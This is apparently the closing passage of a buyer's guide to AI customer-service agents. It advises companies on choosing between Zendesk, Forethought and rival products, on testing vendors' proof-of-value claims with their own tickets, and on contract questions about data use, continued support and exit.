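A company that has neither product should first decide whether it needs a new help desk. If it does and chooses Zendesk, it should start with Zendesk's own agents. An online shop can try the commerce agents, which suit its work and may save it some set-up. A bank would have to build a Custom Agent or wait for the financial version.

A company that likes its current help desk could reasonably consider Forethought alongside Fin, Sierra and Decagon. Forethought suits companies with enough tickets to meet its monthly minimum. A smaller company would do better to write its own procedures in a simpler product.

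Forethought offers no free trial, according to Kharisma. Forethought's *AI agents that get smarter with every customer interaction* instead offers a meeting with projected returns and a "proof-of-value plan". The buyer should write its own test for this plan, using its own tickets and its own definition of a settled request, and keep some of the tickets back until the end. Forethought's staff will presumably help to set up the agent, so the buyer should also record their hours, because an agent that needs two specialists for a month will cost more to maintain than one that the buyer's own administrator set up in a week.

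Companies that want AI mainly for their own employees can wait a little. Gulrajani thinks Zendesk is unlikely to displace ServiceNow within 18 months at large companies with complex IT systems, but considers it a credible choice for medium-sized ones. A pilot in one department, for example to handle laptop requests, would be enough until the October products leave early access.

### Questions for the contract

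All three customers should ask about data use, continued support and exit, but their main worries differ.

| | Forethought customer on another help desk | Zendesk customer considering Forethought | New buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data use | May Zendesk use our tickets to train products for other companies? | Will Forethought keep a second copy of our tickets, and for how long? | Will you delete the tickets from our test if we don't buy? |
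| Continued support | Until what date will you maintain the connection to our help desk? | If our plan later includes this feature, will the extra charge end? | How much notice will you give before retiring this product? |
| Exit | Can we export our Autoflows and the settings for their API calls? | Can we cancel Forethought and keep our Zendesk plan unchanged? | Which records can we take with us, and in what format? |

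Zendesk offers API exports of conversation data from its own AI agents, and Forethought has its Analytics API. A company can use this data to build a test for its next AI agent, but it also needs its procedures. An administrator can copy Autoflows by hand if necessary. The company probably couldn't transfer the models that Triage trained on its tickets, so the next product would have to learn to sort tickets again.

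A year is a sensible minimum for the notice period, because most teams need six to twelve months before an AI agent carries out tasks. A company given less than eight months' notice, as users of Zendesk's Essential agents were, might need human agents to handle refunds again while it built a replacement.
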